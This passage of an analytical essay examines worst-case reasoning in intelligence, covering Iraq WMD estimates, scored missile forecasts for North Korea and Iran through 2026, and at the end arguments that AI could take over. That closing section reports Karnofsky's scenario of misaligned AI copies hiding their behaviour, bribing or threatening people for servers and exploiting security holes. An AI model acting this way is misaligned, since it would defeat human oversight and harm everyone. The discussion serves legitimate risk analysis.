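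When the CIA told senior officials about this disagreement, it added that all the agencies agreed the tubes *could* be used in centrifuges. That was true, and the Energy Department had said so itself, but it showed only that such a use was possible. The purchase was evidence of a nuclear programme only to the extent that Iraq was more likely to buy the tubes if it had such a programme than if it didn't.

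Suppose, to use invented numbers, that an analyst starts with a 30 percent belief that Iraq has a centrifuge programme, and thinks a country with one would have a 50 percent chance of seeking these tubes. If a country that only wanted rockets would have a 5 percent chance of seeking them, learning that Iraq sought them raises the analyst's belief to 81 percent. If that chance is 40 percent, the belief rises only to 35 percent, even though the tubes are equally suitable for centrifuges in both cases.

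The Army's National Ground Intelligence Center called the aluminum tubes Iraq sought poor choices for rocket bodies. Its analysts later told the WMD Commission that they had not known the specifications of the Iraqi rocket, the Italian rocket it copied, or comparable American rockets. The Iraq Survey Group concluded that rockets best explained the purchase.

### Requiring proof of absence

The inquiries into the estimate found two distinct faults. Analysts had accepted as true what nobody could disprove, and the agencies had then overstated their certainty. Senator Jay Rockefeller, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, described both faults when the committee reported in July 2004. *Senators Find Fault With Pre-war Iraq Intelligence* (2004) quotes him as saying that the agencies never questioned the assumption that Iraq had the weapons, and that their judgments "overstated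 what analysts knew".

The first fault concerns how analysts reach a conclusion. The WMD Commission accepted that they had good reason to suspect Iraq, which had used chemical weapons, hidden a large nuclear programme before 1991 and failed to account for old stockpiles. But their hypothesis "hardened into a presumption", and they began to require proof that Iraq had no weapons. CIA nuclear specialists said they could have concluded that Iraq's nuclear programme was dormant only if a reliable, very well-placed human source had told them so.

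After that, analysts discounted almost any evidence against the presumption. They dismissed Iraq's explanation of the tubes as a "cover story". Technical sensors produced more than 1,000 reports on Iraqi weapons between June 2000 and January 2003, but none was definitive and they had little influence. When satellite images contradicted a source on mobile biological laboratories, analysts attributed the discrepancy to Iraqi deception. Some treated a failed search as a sign of how well Iraq could hide its weapons.

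The agencies more than doubled satellite coverage of suspected weapons sites from 2001 to 2002, but the analysts did not know how much it had grown. The extra pictures showed more movement at ammunition depots, which analysts mistook for an increase in chemical weapons activity.

Kerr, Wolfe and colleagues (2005), in *Issues for the US Intelligence Community*, a review by former senior intelligence officers, traced the problem to what the agencies set out to collect. The agencies looked for details of weapons programmes they assumed were active, and hardly looked for signs that the programmes had stopped. Kerr and his colleagues also pointed out that a secretive regime would find it hard to prove it has nothing when everyone expects it to lie.

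### Overstated confidence

The second fault concerns what readers are told, and it can occur without the first. An analyst might weigh the evidence fairly, conclude that Iraq probably has chemical weapons, and then write that it has them. The first fault can also occur without the second, if an analyst presumes guilt but tells the president about the presumption, and the president allows for it.

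The agencies' 2002 estimate on Iraq did not make clear how little they knew or that they had leaned towards the worst case. They conceded that they knew less about Iraq's nuclear programme than before the Gulf War, but only on page 13, after stating twice that the programme was under way. Analysts later told the WMD Commission that they had leaned towards worst-case analysis because American troops might soon have to face whatever weapons Iraq had. That risk was a good reason to take precautions such as issuing gas masks, but the estimate's readers had no way to know that it was closer to an account of what was possible than of what was likely. In a paper on Iraq and al-Qaeda, by contrast, the CIA's counterterrorism analysts had said openly that they were being aggressive in drawing connections.

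Uncertainty also disappeared when analysts built one judgment on another, which the WMD Commission called "layering". A senior chemical weapons analyst recalled that he and his colleagues had been coming to think that Iraq did not have much of a chemical programme. Then a source codenamed Curveball fabricated a report of mobile biological laboratories. The analysts believed it and reasoned that a country hiding biological weapons was probably hiding chemical ones.

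The public version was firmer still. The secret text begins "We judge that Iraq has continued" its weapons programmes, while the CIA's public *Iraq's Weapons of Mass Destruction Programs* (2002) omits "We judge". In 1996 John McLaughlin had conceded that including the word "judge" might have softened the reaction to the 1995 missile estimate. PBS (2004) reported that a British inquiry found much the same fault in Tony Blair's September 2002 dossier, which the inquiry said may have left the impression of "fuller and firmer intelligence" than existed.

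In *Reports, Politics, and Intelligence Failures* (2006), the political scientist Robert Jervis considered the two faults. He thought better analysis would have made the agencies less certain, but would probably not have led them to the opposite conclusion. Saddam Hussein was enduring sanctions and risking a war to obstruct inspectors, and it was hard to see why he would do that with nothing to hide. The Iraq Survey Group concluded that he wanted sanctions lifted but also wanted to look strong, so he destroyed his stockpiles and left others unsure whether he still had them. Few people outside Iraq had taken that idea seriously.

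Jervis also rejected the theory that analysts had simply told the White House what it wanted to hear, and the WMD Commission found no evidence of political pressure on their judgments. Some doubt remains because, as FPRI's *Fixing the Facts or Missing the Mark* (2011) observed, officials who want to win a public argument have no use for cautious estimates, so pressure from them would be expected to produce unusual certainty. Honest overconfidence would also produce it, so the certainty of the estimates does not show whether there was pressure.

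### Whether Iraq repeated the commission's error

Greg Thielmann, who had worked on missile proliferation at the State Department's intelligence bureau, made the best-known case that the Rumsfeld Commission influenced intelligence assessments of Iraq. Thielmann (2003) wrote in *Rumsfeld Reprise* that the agencies had learned from the Commission not to be outdone in forecasting threats. With Iraq, he wrote, "If a capability could not be disproven, it was assumed to exist."

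He had a point about the handling of evidence. The commissioners had urged analysts to go beyond what hard evidence supported and to assume that adversaries were hiding things. Analysts of Iraq did both, and the tubes show the risk of doing so without asking whether a possible explanation is also the best one.

But the commissioners wrote that countries "could" acquire weapons, whereas the agencies wrote that Iraq "has" them. The commissioners did not conclude that Iran possessed an ICBM because nobody could show otherwise. The analysts also had a reason to overcorrect that did not depend on the Rumsfeld Commission. In November 1990 the agencies had judged that Iraq was unlikely to have a nuclear weapon before the late 1990s, and a few months later they discovered that it had been much closer than that. According to the WMD Commission, this shock influenced their work on Iraq for years, and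 in 2002 they were afraid of making the same mistake again.

Reasoning from what could happen had a clearer role among the officials who read the intelligence. According to Lawyers, Guns & Money (2016), the administration treated uncertainty about Iraq's weapons as a reason for war. Condoleezza Rice, the national security adviser, warned against waiting for a smoking gun that might be a mushroom cloud. That argument doesn't require proof that the weapons exist, so a more modest intelligence estimate might not have changed the decision to go to war. It would have made the case for war harder to present to the public, since officials had been citing the weapons as fact.

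The WMD Commission wanted more competing analysis, including formal red teams that were free to argue that a threat was smaller than it looked. It criticised the Team B exercise of the 1970s for arguing only that the threat was larger than the agencies thought. The same criticism could apply to the red team that the Gates panel had proposed in 1996, which was to look for ways a missile threat could arise.

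### Arguments for and against thinking in possibilities

While the inquiries were reporting, several scholars were debating worst-case thinking in general. The sociologist Lee Clarke defended it in *Worst Cases* (2006). He argued that experts and officials tend to ask how probable a disaster is, and treat a low probability as a reason not to ask what would happen if it occurred. Clarke called this second kind of thinking "possibilism" and wanted it to supplement thinking in probabilities, because working through a reactor accident or an asteroid strike, however unlikely, can reveal that nobody has a workable plan.

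The legal scholar Cass Sunstein worried about the opposite mistake. In *Probability Neglect* (2002) he argued that when an outcome arouses strong emotion, people focus on the outcome and almost ignore its likelihood. He cited an experiment by the psychologists Yuval Rottenstreich and Christopher Hsee, in which participants would typically pay $7 to avoid a 1 percent chance of a painful electric shock and only $10 to avoid a 99 percent chance. When the penalty was losing $20, the amounts were $1 and $18. If officials respond to a mushroom cloud as those participants did to a shock, a description of the worst case will persuade them more than evidence of how likely it is. In *Worst-Case Scenarios* (2007) Sunstein applied this argument to Cheney's doctrine and stressed that precautions, such as war, have worst cases of their own.

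In *The Problem of Uncertainty in Strategic Planning* (2006), the defence analyst Michael Fitzsimmons examined the Pentagon's planning. He accepted that planners cannot predict much, but objected that leaders still have to choose, and if they dismiss formal forecasts as hopeless, they will choose by whatever they already believe. Emphasising uncertainty can therefore make them more confident in their own hunches. Rumsfeld's February 2002 briefing fits this well, since he invoked unknown unknowns on one question and made a flat assertion on another.

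In his 1978 article *Analysis, War, and Decision*, Richard Betts, who studies intelligence and surprise attack, had considered the advice to "assume the worst." He wrote that acting on every threatening interpretation is very expensive and may provoke the enemy it is meant to guard against. People also stop responding to an alarm that keeps sounding. A missile warning that officials repeat every year under "some plausible scenarios" has the same problem.

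Clarke's argument is strongest when someone is looking for gaps in preparation, and the others' arguments are strongest when someone has to pay to fill those gaps. The calculation below separates the two tasks.

### When a gap justifies building early

In this example, with invented figures, a hostile state needs five years to develop a missile, and the programme stays hidden for the first three. A defence takes seven years to build.

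warning time = 5 − 3 = 2 years

gap = 7 − 2 = 5 years

If the government waits for evidence before it starts building, it may be undefended for five years. A possibility estimate is enough to establish this. It also shows that better surveillance alone cannot solve the problem, because detecting the programme on its first day would still leave a two-year gap. The government would also have to shorten the building time, perhaps by doing the design work in advance.

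Whether to start building now is another matter. On average, building early pays if

probability of the threat > cost of building early ÷ loss averted

Here the probability is the chance that the missile appears during the gap, and the loss averted is the average damage the defence would prevent if the missile did appear. Suppose that building early costs an extra $20 billion and that a successful attack would do $2 trillion of damage. If the state were certain to fire its missile and the defence were certain to stop it, the loss averted would be the full $2 trillion, and building early would be worth the extra cost at any probability above 1 percent, which is Cheney's threshold.

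Now suppose a state with such a missile has only a 10 percent chance of firing it, because it fears retaliation, and the defence works half the time. The loss averted falls to $100 billion and the threshold rises to 20 percent. Someone who thinks the missile has a 10 percent chance of appearing would build the defence in the first case and wait in the second.

Supporters of missile defence could object that this leaves out intimidation, since a state might use its missile to keep the United States out of a regional war without firing it. Counting intimidation would raise the loss averted and so lower the threshold. Either way, the answer depends on how likely the threat is, and an estimate of what is possible does not include that.

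### Many steps and many routes

A second invented example shows why people who accept the same facts can disagree about that likelihood. A state must complete six steps to threaten the United States, such as building an engine, separating the stages and making a warhead light enough to carry. Each has a 70 percent chance of success, given that the earlier ones have succeeded. The chance of completing all six is

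0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 ≈ 0.12

A sequence of events can probably fail even when each step is more likely than not to succeed, because the probabilities multiply. Sceptics rely on this when they ask for the odds of each stage in a frightening scenario. Few readers multiply those odds themselves, so a scenario that seems plausible at every step can seem plausible as a whole.

But the state may have more than one way to succeed. With four independent routes, each with the same 12 percent chance, the chance that at least one works is

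1 − (1 − 0.12)⁴ ≈ 0.39, using the unrounded figure for each route

Arguments for alarm rely on the number of possible routes to a threat. A critic can show that each route is improbable and still be wrong to dismiss the threat, because the defender has to worry about all of them. The Rumsfeld Commission's list of shortcuts was persuasive for this reason. It included buying a missile, basing it abroad and launching it from a ship.

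The 39 percent figure assumes that the routes are independent, and real ones rarely are. For example, a missile fired from a ship and an ICBM fired from home both require a working warhead and a government willing to threaten the United States. If the four routes share their first three steps but not their last three, each still has a 12 percent chance of working, but the chance that at least one works falls to about 28 percent. If they share all six steps, that chance falls to 12 percent.

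Both sides can also abuse the arithmetic. A sceptic can divide the work into ever smaller steps and give each a 70 percent chance of success, although a team that has mastered the first few has probably shown that it can manage the rest. If each step has a 90 percent chance, all six steps in a six-step project will succeed 53 percent of the time. Someone raising the alarm can keep adding routes that are versions of the same one. An analyst needs evidence about how often similar projects have succeeded and which obstacles the routes share to settle such an argument.

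## 2003 to 2026: How the missile forecasts turned out

In July 2003, five years after the Rumsfeld Commission reported, Greg Thielmann compared its warnings with events and concluded that the commissioners had been badly wrong. He was not neutral, because until 2002 he had run an office in the State Department's intelligence bureau, which by his account was the only agency to dissent publicly from the more alarming forecasts of the time. But his main evidence was easy to check. Since the report came out, no new missile power had flown an ICBM or any missile with even half an ICBM's range.

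Thielmann knew that the commission's five-year estimate started from a country's decision to build the missiles. But he pointed out that the commissioners had also described North Korea and Iran as "even now pursuing" missiles to threaten US territory, which suggested that both governments had already decided. The commissioners were therefore wrong either about how fast such countries could work or about what those governments intended.

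This is a better test than counting five years from the report, because it checks the commission's claims about capability and intent together. It works less well for North Korea, which had promised in September 1999 to stop long-range tests and was still keeping that promise in 2003. Without flight tests, outsiders could not tell whether its engineers were nearly ready or had barely started.

Thielmann also accused the commissioners of treating very different payloads as one danger. A nuclear warhead is much heavier than a chemical or biological one, so a rocket that can carry a few kilograms of germs to Alaska may be unable to carry a nuclear warhead that far. Critics of the claim that the Taepo Dong 1 was an intercontinental weapon called its tiny payload the "golf ball of death". The heat of re-entry can also kill biological agents, and a chemical weapon has to land close to its target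 in suitable weather.

His last objection was that the commissioners had ignored deterrence. The United States would know at once who had fired an ICBM, and the attacker could expect devastating retaliation. A government that wanted to deter an American invasion could threaten the invading troops with shorter-range missiles. This objection applies more to whether a government would use an ICBM than to whether it would build one, and North Korea went on to build several.

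### What the three countries built

North Korea ended its halt on testing in 2006. Its main long-range launches up to the end of 2017 were as follows.

| Date | Rocket | Result |
|---|---|---|
| July 2006 | Taepo Dong 2 | Failed within a minute of launch |
| April 2009 | Unha-2, a satellite launcher developed from the Taepo Dong 2 | Flew over Japan but did not reach orbit |
| April 2012 | Unha-3 satellite launcher | Broke up soon after launch |
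| December 2012 | Unha-3 | Put a satellite into orbit |
| 4 July 2017 | Hwasong-14 | First successful flight of a North Korean ICBM |
| 28 July 2017 | Hwasong-14 | Flew higher and for longer |
| 29 November 2017 | Hwasong-15 | Climbed to about 4,500 km |

The three 2017 flights went almost straight up and came down within about 1,000 km of the launch site. Analysts used the height of each flight to work out how far the missile would go on a flatter path. The Hwasong-15 appeared able to reach anywhere in the United States with a light enough warhead. Analysts could learn less from the flights about whether a warhead would survive re-entry on a normal path.

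The Taepo Dong 2, the missile that most worried forecasters in the 1990s, never entered service as a weapon. The Hwasong missiles used a newer engine that burned more energetic storable liquids. In 1995 the agencies had noted that North Korea lacked such an engine.

Iran first put a satellite into orbit in February 2009, using a rocket called Safir. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Iran's Ballistic Missile Programs* (2025), the Safir was reportedly developed from the Shahab-3, a medium-range missile that American analysts trace to North Korea's No Dong. Iran later flew larger satellite launchers, including the liquid-fuelled Simorgh and the Revolutionary Guard's solid-fuelled Ghaem-100, but it has never tested an ICBM.

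Iraq had no ICBM programme whose timing could be compared with the commission's forecast. The American invasion removed Saddam Hussein's government in April 2003, less than five years after the commission's report.

### How close a satellite launcher is to a missile

Much of the scoring depends on whether a satellite launcher counts as an ICBM. Some physics helps here. Leaving out air resistance and the Earth's rotation, the lowest speed at which a missile can cover a given distance is

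speed = √(gR × 2s ÷ (1 + s)), where s = sin(distance ÷ 2R)

Here g is the acceleration due to gravity, R is the Earth's radius (6,371 km) and the angle is in radians.

| Distance | Lowest speed after the engines stop |
|---|---|
| 2,000 km | 4.1 km per second |
| 4,000 km | 5.4 km per second |
| 10,000 km, roughly Tehran to Washington | 7.2 km per second |
| Low orbit | 7.9 km per second |

A rocket that reaches orbit is moving faster than an ICBM needs to. But Iran's first satellite weighed under 30 kg, and the Safir rocket that launched it was far too small to carry a nuclear warhead to the United States. A satellite launch also doesn't test whether a warhead is protected against the heat of re-entry. That heating rises roughly with the cube of the warhead's speed, so in air of the same density a warhead arriving from 10,000 km away heats up about five times as fast as one arriving from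 2,000 km.

### Scoring the forecasts

Scoring a forecast fairly requires a resolution criterion, a rule fixed in advance for deciding whether the forecast came true. The forecasters of the 1990s only partly specified these rules, so the table fills the gaps with the most natural reading of each document.

| Forecast | Claim | Resolution criterion | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agencies, 1995 | No country beyond the declared nuclear powers will acquire a missile able to threaten the 48 contiguous states or Canada by 2010 | Does any new country have such a missile by the end of 2010? | Correct |
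| Commission, 1998: North Korea and Iran | Each could cause major destruction in the United States within about five years of a decision to acquire the means | Does a determined effort produce such a missile within about five years of the decision? | Cannot be scored without the date of the decision |
| Commission, 1998: Iraq | The same, within ten years | The same, with ten years | Never tested |
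| Agencies, 1999: North Korea | The United States will most likely face an ICBM threat from it by 2015 | Is there a successful flight by the end of 2015? | Correct if a satellite launcher counts (December 2012); otherwise wrong by about two years |
| Agencies, 1999: Iran | Probably, by 2015 | The same | Correct only if even a very small satellite launcher counts |
| Agencies, 1999: Iraq | Possibly, by 2015 | None, since "possibly" fits either result | No missile |

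The 1995 forecast held through its end date. The Unha-2 launch of April 2009 came closest to being an exception, but the rocket failed, carried no warhead and was not in service. The agencies had also expected North Korea to have a longer-range ICBM in service sometime after 2010, and the 2017 tests fit that expectation well.

One correct forecast is only modest evidence that the analysts had the odds right. They put each country's chance of deploying an ICBM by 2010 below 5 percent. A critic who put the overall chance of a new ICBM at 30 percent would still have given a 70 percent chance to there being none. If the agencies' overall figure was 5 percent, the result favours them over that critic by only 95 to 70. The analysts were also too pessimistic about the Taepo Dong 2, in an estimate that Republicans had called complacent. Some thought the missile could be operational by 2000 and others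 by 2005 at the earliest, but it first flew in 2006 and failed.

The 1999 estimate is harder to score because the agencies had changed their standard for dating a threat. They now used what they called "initial threat availability", and Thielmann wrote that the first flight of either a missile or a satellite launcher could qualify. He asked whether the flight had to succeed completely and whether one success was enough.

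The choice of rule can reverse the ranking of forecasters. In 1999 the analysts split into three groups over Iran. Suppose the groups had put the chance of a threat by 2015 at 85, 60 and 30 percent (the agencies published no such figures). A common way to score a forecast is to square the difference between the probability and the result, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. A lower score is better.

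| Probability of an Iranian threat by 2015 | Score if the 2009 satellite launch counts | Score if only an ICBM counts |
|---|---|---|
| 85 percent | 0.02 | 0.72 |
| 60 percent | 0.16 | 0.36 |
| 30 percent | 0.49 | 0.09 |

The most worried analysts rank either first or last, depending on the rule used to judge the forecasts. Whether a country had an ICBM is the better criterion, because a reader in 1999 would have taken "ICBM threats" to mean missiles that could deliver a weapon to the United States. By that standard, the agencies were wrong about Iran and somewhat early about North Korea.

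The agencies had also thought that North Korea would probably test the Taepo Dong 2 in 1999. Thielmann counted this as a failed prediction, but the agencies had allowed for political interruptions, and the halt on testing that September was one.

Thielmann's old bureau made a more accurate forecast. In February 2001 Tom Fingar, one of its leaders, told the Senate Intelligence Committee that among the states seeking long-range missiles, only North Korea could threaten American territory with one that decade, and only if it resumed testing. North Korea did resume testing, but without success before 2010. Iran or Iraq could have proved Fingar wrong by developing a missile that could reach American territory, but neither they nor any other country on the list came close.

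A harsher scholarly assessment, published in 2015, compared the 1999 estimate with events and found it overly pessimistic and politicised. It concluded that worst-case thinking had led to a rushed testing programme, a premature deployment of missile defences in the United States and an oversized system in Europe. The Hwasong tests in 2017 weaken the finding of excessive pessimism as far as North Korea is concerned. They do much less to justify the rush, since the United States began deploying interceptors in 2004, 13 years before North Korea flew an ICBM.

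### Three start dates for one missile

The 1998 forecast cannot be scored because nobody outside North Korea knows when its leaders decided to build an ICBM, or whether they made a single decision. The time from decision to the first successful ICBM flight, in July 2017, varies widely across three plausible decision dates.

| Assumed date of decision | Reason for choosing it | Time to July 2017 |
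|---|---|---|
| About 1988 | Robert Walpole's estimate in 1998 | 29 years |
| 1998 | The commissioners wrote that North Korea was already pursuing such missiles | 19 years |
| 2012 | North Korea paraded a new design for a road-mobile ICBM | 5 years |

The commissioners look almost exactly right if the last date, 2012, is used, but wrong by a factor of about four to six if either of the first two is used. The 2012 date has some merit, because the Hwasong missiles derived little from the Taepo Dong 2 and may have come from a new effort under Kim Jong Un, who had taken power the previous December. But anyone who chooses that date after seeing the result is adjusting the forecast to match what happened.

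### The case for the commissioners

Defenders of the commission can point out that North Korea, a poor and isolated country, built missiles that can reach the whole United States. The commissioners had named North Korea as a danger when the intelligence agencies' main forecast was that it would not have such missiles before 2010.

North Korea's development of an ICBM also resembles the commission's account. The agencies had assumed in 1995 that a new ICBM would need about five years of flight tests. North Korea flew its first in July 2017, flew a larger one less than five months later and then declared its nuclear force complete. It had similarly shortened testing of the No Dong in the 1990s. A planner who relied on a long series of tests for warning would have had less time than expected.

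Defenders can add that the five-year estimate applied only to a determined state with foreign help, so years when North Korea suspended its tests or Iran had other priorities do not count against it. Sanctions, export controls and sabotage may also have slowed programmes that would otherwise have finished within five years.

### The case against

These defences remove most of the forecast's content, because if every delay means that the state was not yet determined, or that somebody slowed it down, no delay can show that five years was too short. The commissioners had encouraged readers to treat the threat as urgent, and a government that used the report to plan for 2003 would have been preparing for a missile that did not arrive until 2017.

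Iran is harder for the commission's defenders to explain. The commissioners said that Iran wanted to threaten US territory and could fly an ICBM within five years of deciding to do so. Twenty-eight years later, it has not flown one. Thielmann's dilemma is therefore much stronger now than it was in 2003. Either Iran did not want an ICBM enough to build it, in which case the claim about intent misled readers, or it wanted one and could not build it in five years.

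The other routes to an attack have not produced one either. Thielmann noted in 2003 that none of the commission's "plausible scenarios", such as launching short-range missiles from ships near the American coast, had materialised. Since then, no hostile new missile power has based missiles within range of the United States in another country or bought a complete ICBM. The routes may have been possible, but this record suggests that they were poor guides to what governments would choose.

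The commissioners were right that North Korea could build a missile able to reach the United States and that it might skip the usual tests. No case clearly confirms their five-year estimate, and later events have counted against their claim about Iran's priorities.

### Sixty missiles on a chart

The American government was still publishing forecasts of this kind about Iran in 2025. A one-page chart from the Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency, DIA (2025), lists the number of missiles four countries had at the time and its forecasts for 2035. It shows Iran with no ICBMs in 2025 and 60 in 2035, ten more than North Korea. In the text above the figures, DIA wrote only that Iran's satellite launchers gave it a way to build a "militarily-viable ICBM" by 2035, "should Tehran decide" to do so.

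The sentence is a possibility estimate, unlike the figure of 60, which appears in a row with Chinese and Russian missiles that DIA expects. DIA marked the condition on the accompanying map with a dashed line for "potential Iranian capability", but it put no such mark on the number.

Readers can turn an estimate of what could happen into a prediction, as *The Washington Times* did. In May 2025 it reported that Tehran could have 60 of the missiles "if Iran decides to deploy" them (The Washington Times, 2025). In January 2026 it first reported that Iran "could field up to 60" and, one sentence later, that it "will field 60" by 2035 (The Washington Times, 2026).

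DIA released the chart to show the threats that Golden Dome, President Trump's planned nationwide missile defence, would counter. According to PISM, a Polish institute of international affairs, the administration put the cost at $175 billion through 2028 and announced the plan without first getting a formal National Intelligence Estimate. Iran's projected 60 missiles were a small part of the case for Golden Dome, since DIA projected 700 ICBMs for China and 400 for Russia.

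### "Soon"

In his State of the Union address on 24 February 2026, Trump said that Iran was working on missiles that "will soon reach" the United States. Two days later, *Trump Iranian missile claim unsupported by U.S. intelligence, say sources* (Landay, Pamuk and Slattery 2026, Reuters) reported that three people familiar with the intelligence considered this exaggerated. Two of them said the 2025 assessment had not changed. One thought that even with Chinese or North Korean help, Iran would need up to eight years to produce an operational ICBM. The sources acknowledged that there might be a newer report they had not seen.

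Marco Rubio, the secretary of state, was more careful than Trump. He said Iran was on a pathway to "one day" being able to develop such weapons, and declined to guess when. Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, said Iran deliberately kept the range of its missiles below 2,000 km.

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February. In a video announcing the attack, Trump said that Iran's missiles "could soon reach the American homeland", as Sherman (2026) reported for PolitiFact. Four days earlier he had also said "soon", but with "will" instead of "could". He gave several reasons for the war, including the missiles and Iran's nuclear programme.

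Trump said "soon" without giving a date, so no missed deadline could prove him wrong. But most listeners would not have taken "soon" to mean eight or nine years, and the published intelligence did not support a shorter timeline. The eight-or-nine-year estimate also depended on a decision that the agencies did not say Iran had made.

Daryl Kimball, who directs the Arms Control Association, told PolitiFact that the agencies had been saying since the mid-1990s that Iran might have an ICBM in a decade. This is roughly right, although the 1995 estimate put the missile at least 15 years away and in 1999 most analysts thought Iran could test one within a few years. One would expect the date to keep receding if Iran had never decided to build the missile. But Iran had learned to launch satellites in the meantime, which should have shortened the time it needed. The estimate was still about a decade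 in 2025, which suggests that the five-year figure of 1998 was too low or that the later analysts were too cautious.

David Albright, a former UN nuclear inspector, told Reuters that Iran could launch something a very long way but needed "lots of work" on a re-entry vehicle. Israeli air strikes in 2024 and 2025 had also badly damaged Iran's missile factories.

Eighteen days into the war, the director of national intelligence, Tulsi Gabbard, presented the agencies' Annual Threat Assessment to the Senate. The written version, as quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Missile threat to grow exponentially over the next decade*, repeated DIA's wording about developing an ICBM by 2035. But Gabbard (2026), in *DNI Gabbard Opening Statement as Delivered to SSCI*, told senators that Iran had technology it could use to "begin to develop" one before 2035 if it tried. This is a much weaker claim than finishing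 one by then, since Iran could have begun immediately. She added that the agencies would revise the judgment once they knew the effect of the war.

Gabbard also said that the number of missiles threatening the United States would grow to more than 16,000 by 2035. That total probably came from DIA's chart, whose 2035 figures add up to about 16,500, including Iran's hypothetical 60. Those 60 barely change the sum, but the total was again given without the condition attached to them.

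### The launch at Diego Garcia

Two days after Gabbard spoke, Iran reportedly fired two ballistic missiles at Diego Garcia, an Indian Ocean island with a joint American and British base. *Iran conflict 2026* (Binnie, Barton and Niranjan, 2026) reports that Israel and Britain confirmed the launch, and that Pete Hegseth, the US defence secretary, told a Senate committee in April that he had seen "a 4,000 km-range missile" fired at the island. The base is about 3,800 km from the nearest part of Iran. Iran denied the launch and called the reports a false-flag operation.

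Neither missile reached the base. One failed in flight, and an American destroyer fired an interceptor at the other. Accounts differ on whether the interceptor hit.

Analysts disagree about what Iran fired. Markus Schiller, a missile specialist interviewed by the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI, thought the obvious candidate was the Khorramshahr, a single-stage missile that Iran says can carry up to 1,800 kg for 2,000 km. With a very light warhead, it might just reach the island. Israel's military chief described a two-stage missile, which would suggest a converted satellite launcher. Kasapoglu, writing for the Hudson Institute, favoured that explanation, and an analyst quoted in RUSI's *The United Kingdom* (2026) suggested an improvised Simorgh. Schiller noted that the Khorramshahr's warhead separates in flight, so observers might have seen two objects and assumed two stages.

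Lair, in *Going ballistic*, also thought a lightened Khorramshahr more likely, but would not have been surprised by a converted Ghaem-100 satellite launcher. His colleagues had calculated that the Ghaem-100 could carry a 1,000 kg warhead about 4,300 km. The difference matters for any forecast because a Khorramshahr with almost no payload is close to its limit, while a satellite launcher that Iran had successfully turned into a weapon would be a step towards an ICBM.

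The launch gives some support to the commission's way of thinking. Iran apparently doubled its declared range overnight, during a war, without first testing the weapon at that distance. Schiller and others had long pointed out that the 2,000 km limit was a policy, but analysts who took it as a limit on what Iran's missiles could do would have been surprised. The launch also complicates the 2015 criticism that the European missile defence was oversized. NATO had built that system partly to counter intermediate-range missiles from Iran, and its sites use the same type of interceptor as the American destroyer.

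A range of 4,000 km is weak evidence for Trump's claim about the United States, because reaching 10,000 km takes about a third more speed from the same rocket, or a bigger rocket, as well as a better heat shield. Lair thought the payload at 4,000 km was probably too small to matter militarily, even if it hit something.

### After the ceasefire

In April, after 38 days of war, the White House's *Peace Through Strength* (2026) said that American forces had "razed" Iran's ballistic missile arsenal and its capacity to make more. By November, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *US Intel Says Iran Still Has 2,500 Missiles* (2026), US intelligence estimated that Iran still had 1,500 to 2,500 missiles, a judgment officials described as low-confidence.

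The war may have changed Iran's intentions more than its ability to build missiles. In June, 85 Iranian officials wrote to the new supreme leader, Mojtaba Khamenei, promising to support the defence industry until its missiles could reach "the offices of the killers" of his father. Experts at the Institute for the Study of War, an American research group, read this as a call for missiles that could hit the United States, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Iranian officials demand Khamenei order ICBM development*. Yaakov Amidror, a former Israeli national security adviser, dismissed the letter as propaganda, although he believed Iran had long wanted such a missile.

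On 7 November the Revolutionary Guard's spokesman announced that Iran's 2,000 km limit on missile range no longer applied, but he gave no new range and named no new missile, as International Business Times' *Iran's Revolutionary Guard Says It Lifted Its Limits on Ballistic Missile Range* (2026) reported. A week later Tasnim, a news agency close to the Guard, suggested that Iran could develop missiles able to strike the United States and put the range needed to reach the East Coast at about 10,000 km, according to Israel National News' *IRGC-linked outlet says Iran could develop missiles that reach US* (2026).

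Analysts saw Iran working on something more modest. The Jerusalem Post's *Iran reportedly developing new missiles despite US economic pressure* describes an assessment of 24 November that the Guard was combining parts of existing medium-range missiles to make them faster and harder to intercept. Trump warned at a rally in October that Iran could target American cities, according to Daily Pakistan's *Trump warns Iran could Target Europe, US Cities* (2026). In late November he said its missiles could reach Europe but not the United States, as Pavithran (2026) reported in *'Nuclear holocaust'*.

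William Graham complained in 1999 that the agencies relied too much on intentions, which can change. Iran's range limit supports his point, because it rested on a leader's order and ended with an announcement. But lifting the limit does not mean that Iran has decided to build an ICBM. If Iran did decide to build one in November 2026, the commission's five-year figure would allow a first flight by about the end of 2031, and the eight years that Reuters' source gave would put an operational missile in late 2034. Judging either forecast will require knowing whether Iran ever made that decision.

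## 2021 to 2024: Arguments that AI could take over and that it would

An AI takeover would mean AI systems gaining power over humanity that humans cannot take back. Developers train an AI system by keeping whatever performs well on some measure, rather than writing out its goals, so it may pursue goals they did not intend. Researchers call such a system misaligned. Almost any goal is easier to reach with money, computers and allies, and hard to reach after a shutdown, so a capable misaligned system might try to gain power and keep it.

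Writers on AI discuss a system's propensity, meaning how readily it does something it can do, much as missile analysts discussed a government's intent. In 2022 Holden Karnofsky argued that AI systems could defeat humanity, but he left the question of why they would try for later. A year earlier, Joe Carlsmith had estimated the probability of the whole sequence, from building such systems to permanently losing control of them.

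### Hundreds of millions of copies

Karnofsky, who then helped run Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety research, made his argument in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022), published on his blog, Cold Takes. He used "defeat" to mean killing, enslaving or forcibly containing everyone. He wrote that he was not yet discussing "whether, or why, AIs might attack human civilization". He asked readers to suppose that, for some strange reason, people kept building AI systems that worked together to overthrow humanity.

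Earlier writers had mostly imagined a machine far cleverer than any human. Karnofsky thought that machines no cleverer than people would be dangerous enough, because there could be so many of them. Training an AI system takes far more computing power than running one copy of it. He took his figures from a report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra and assumed that human-level AI would arrive around 2036, needing 10³⁰ calculations to train and 10¹⁴ per second to run. The computing power used for training could then support

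10³⁰ ÷ 10¹⁴ = 10¹⁶ seconds of work, or about 300 million years

That is 300 million copies working for a year each, equal to about 6 percent of the world's working-age population and more than 100 times the size of the US armed forces. The copies could earn money to rent more computers and find ways to run more copies on each one, so their number might soon reach billions.

Karnofsky answered the objection that people could try to unplug the servers by arguing that the AI systems would mostly behave until they had somewhere safe to operate. The systems might bribe or threaten people into renting servers for them, or use security holes to hide what they were doing on a company's own machines. He expected some warning signs, but pointed out that people can go from peace to civil war very quickly.

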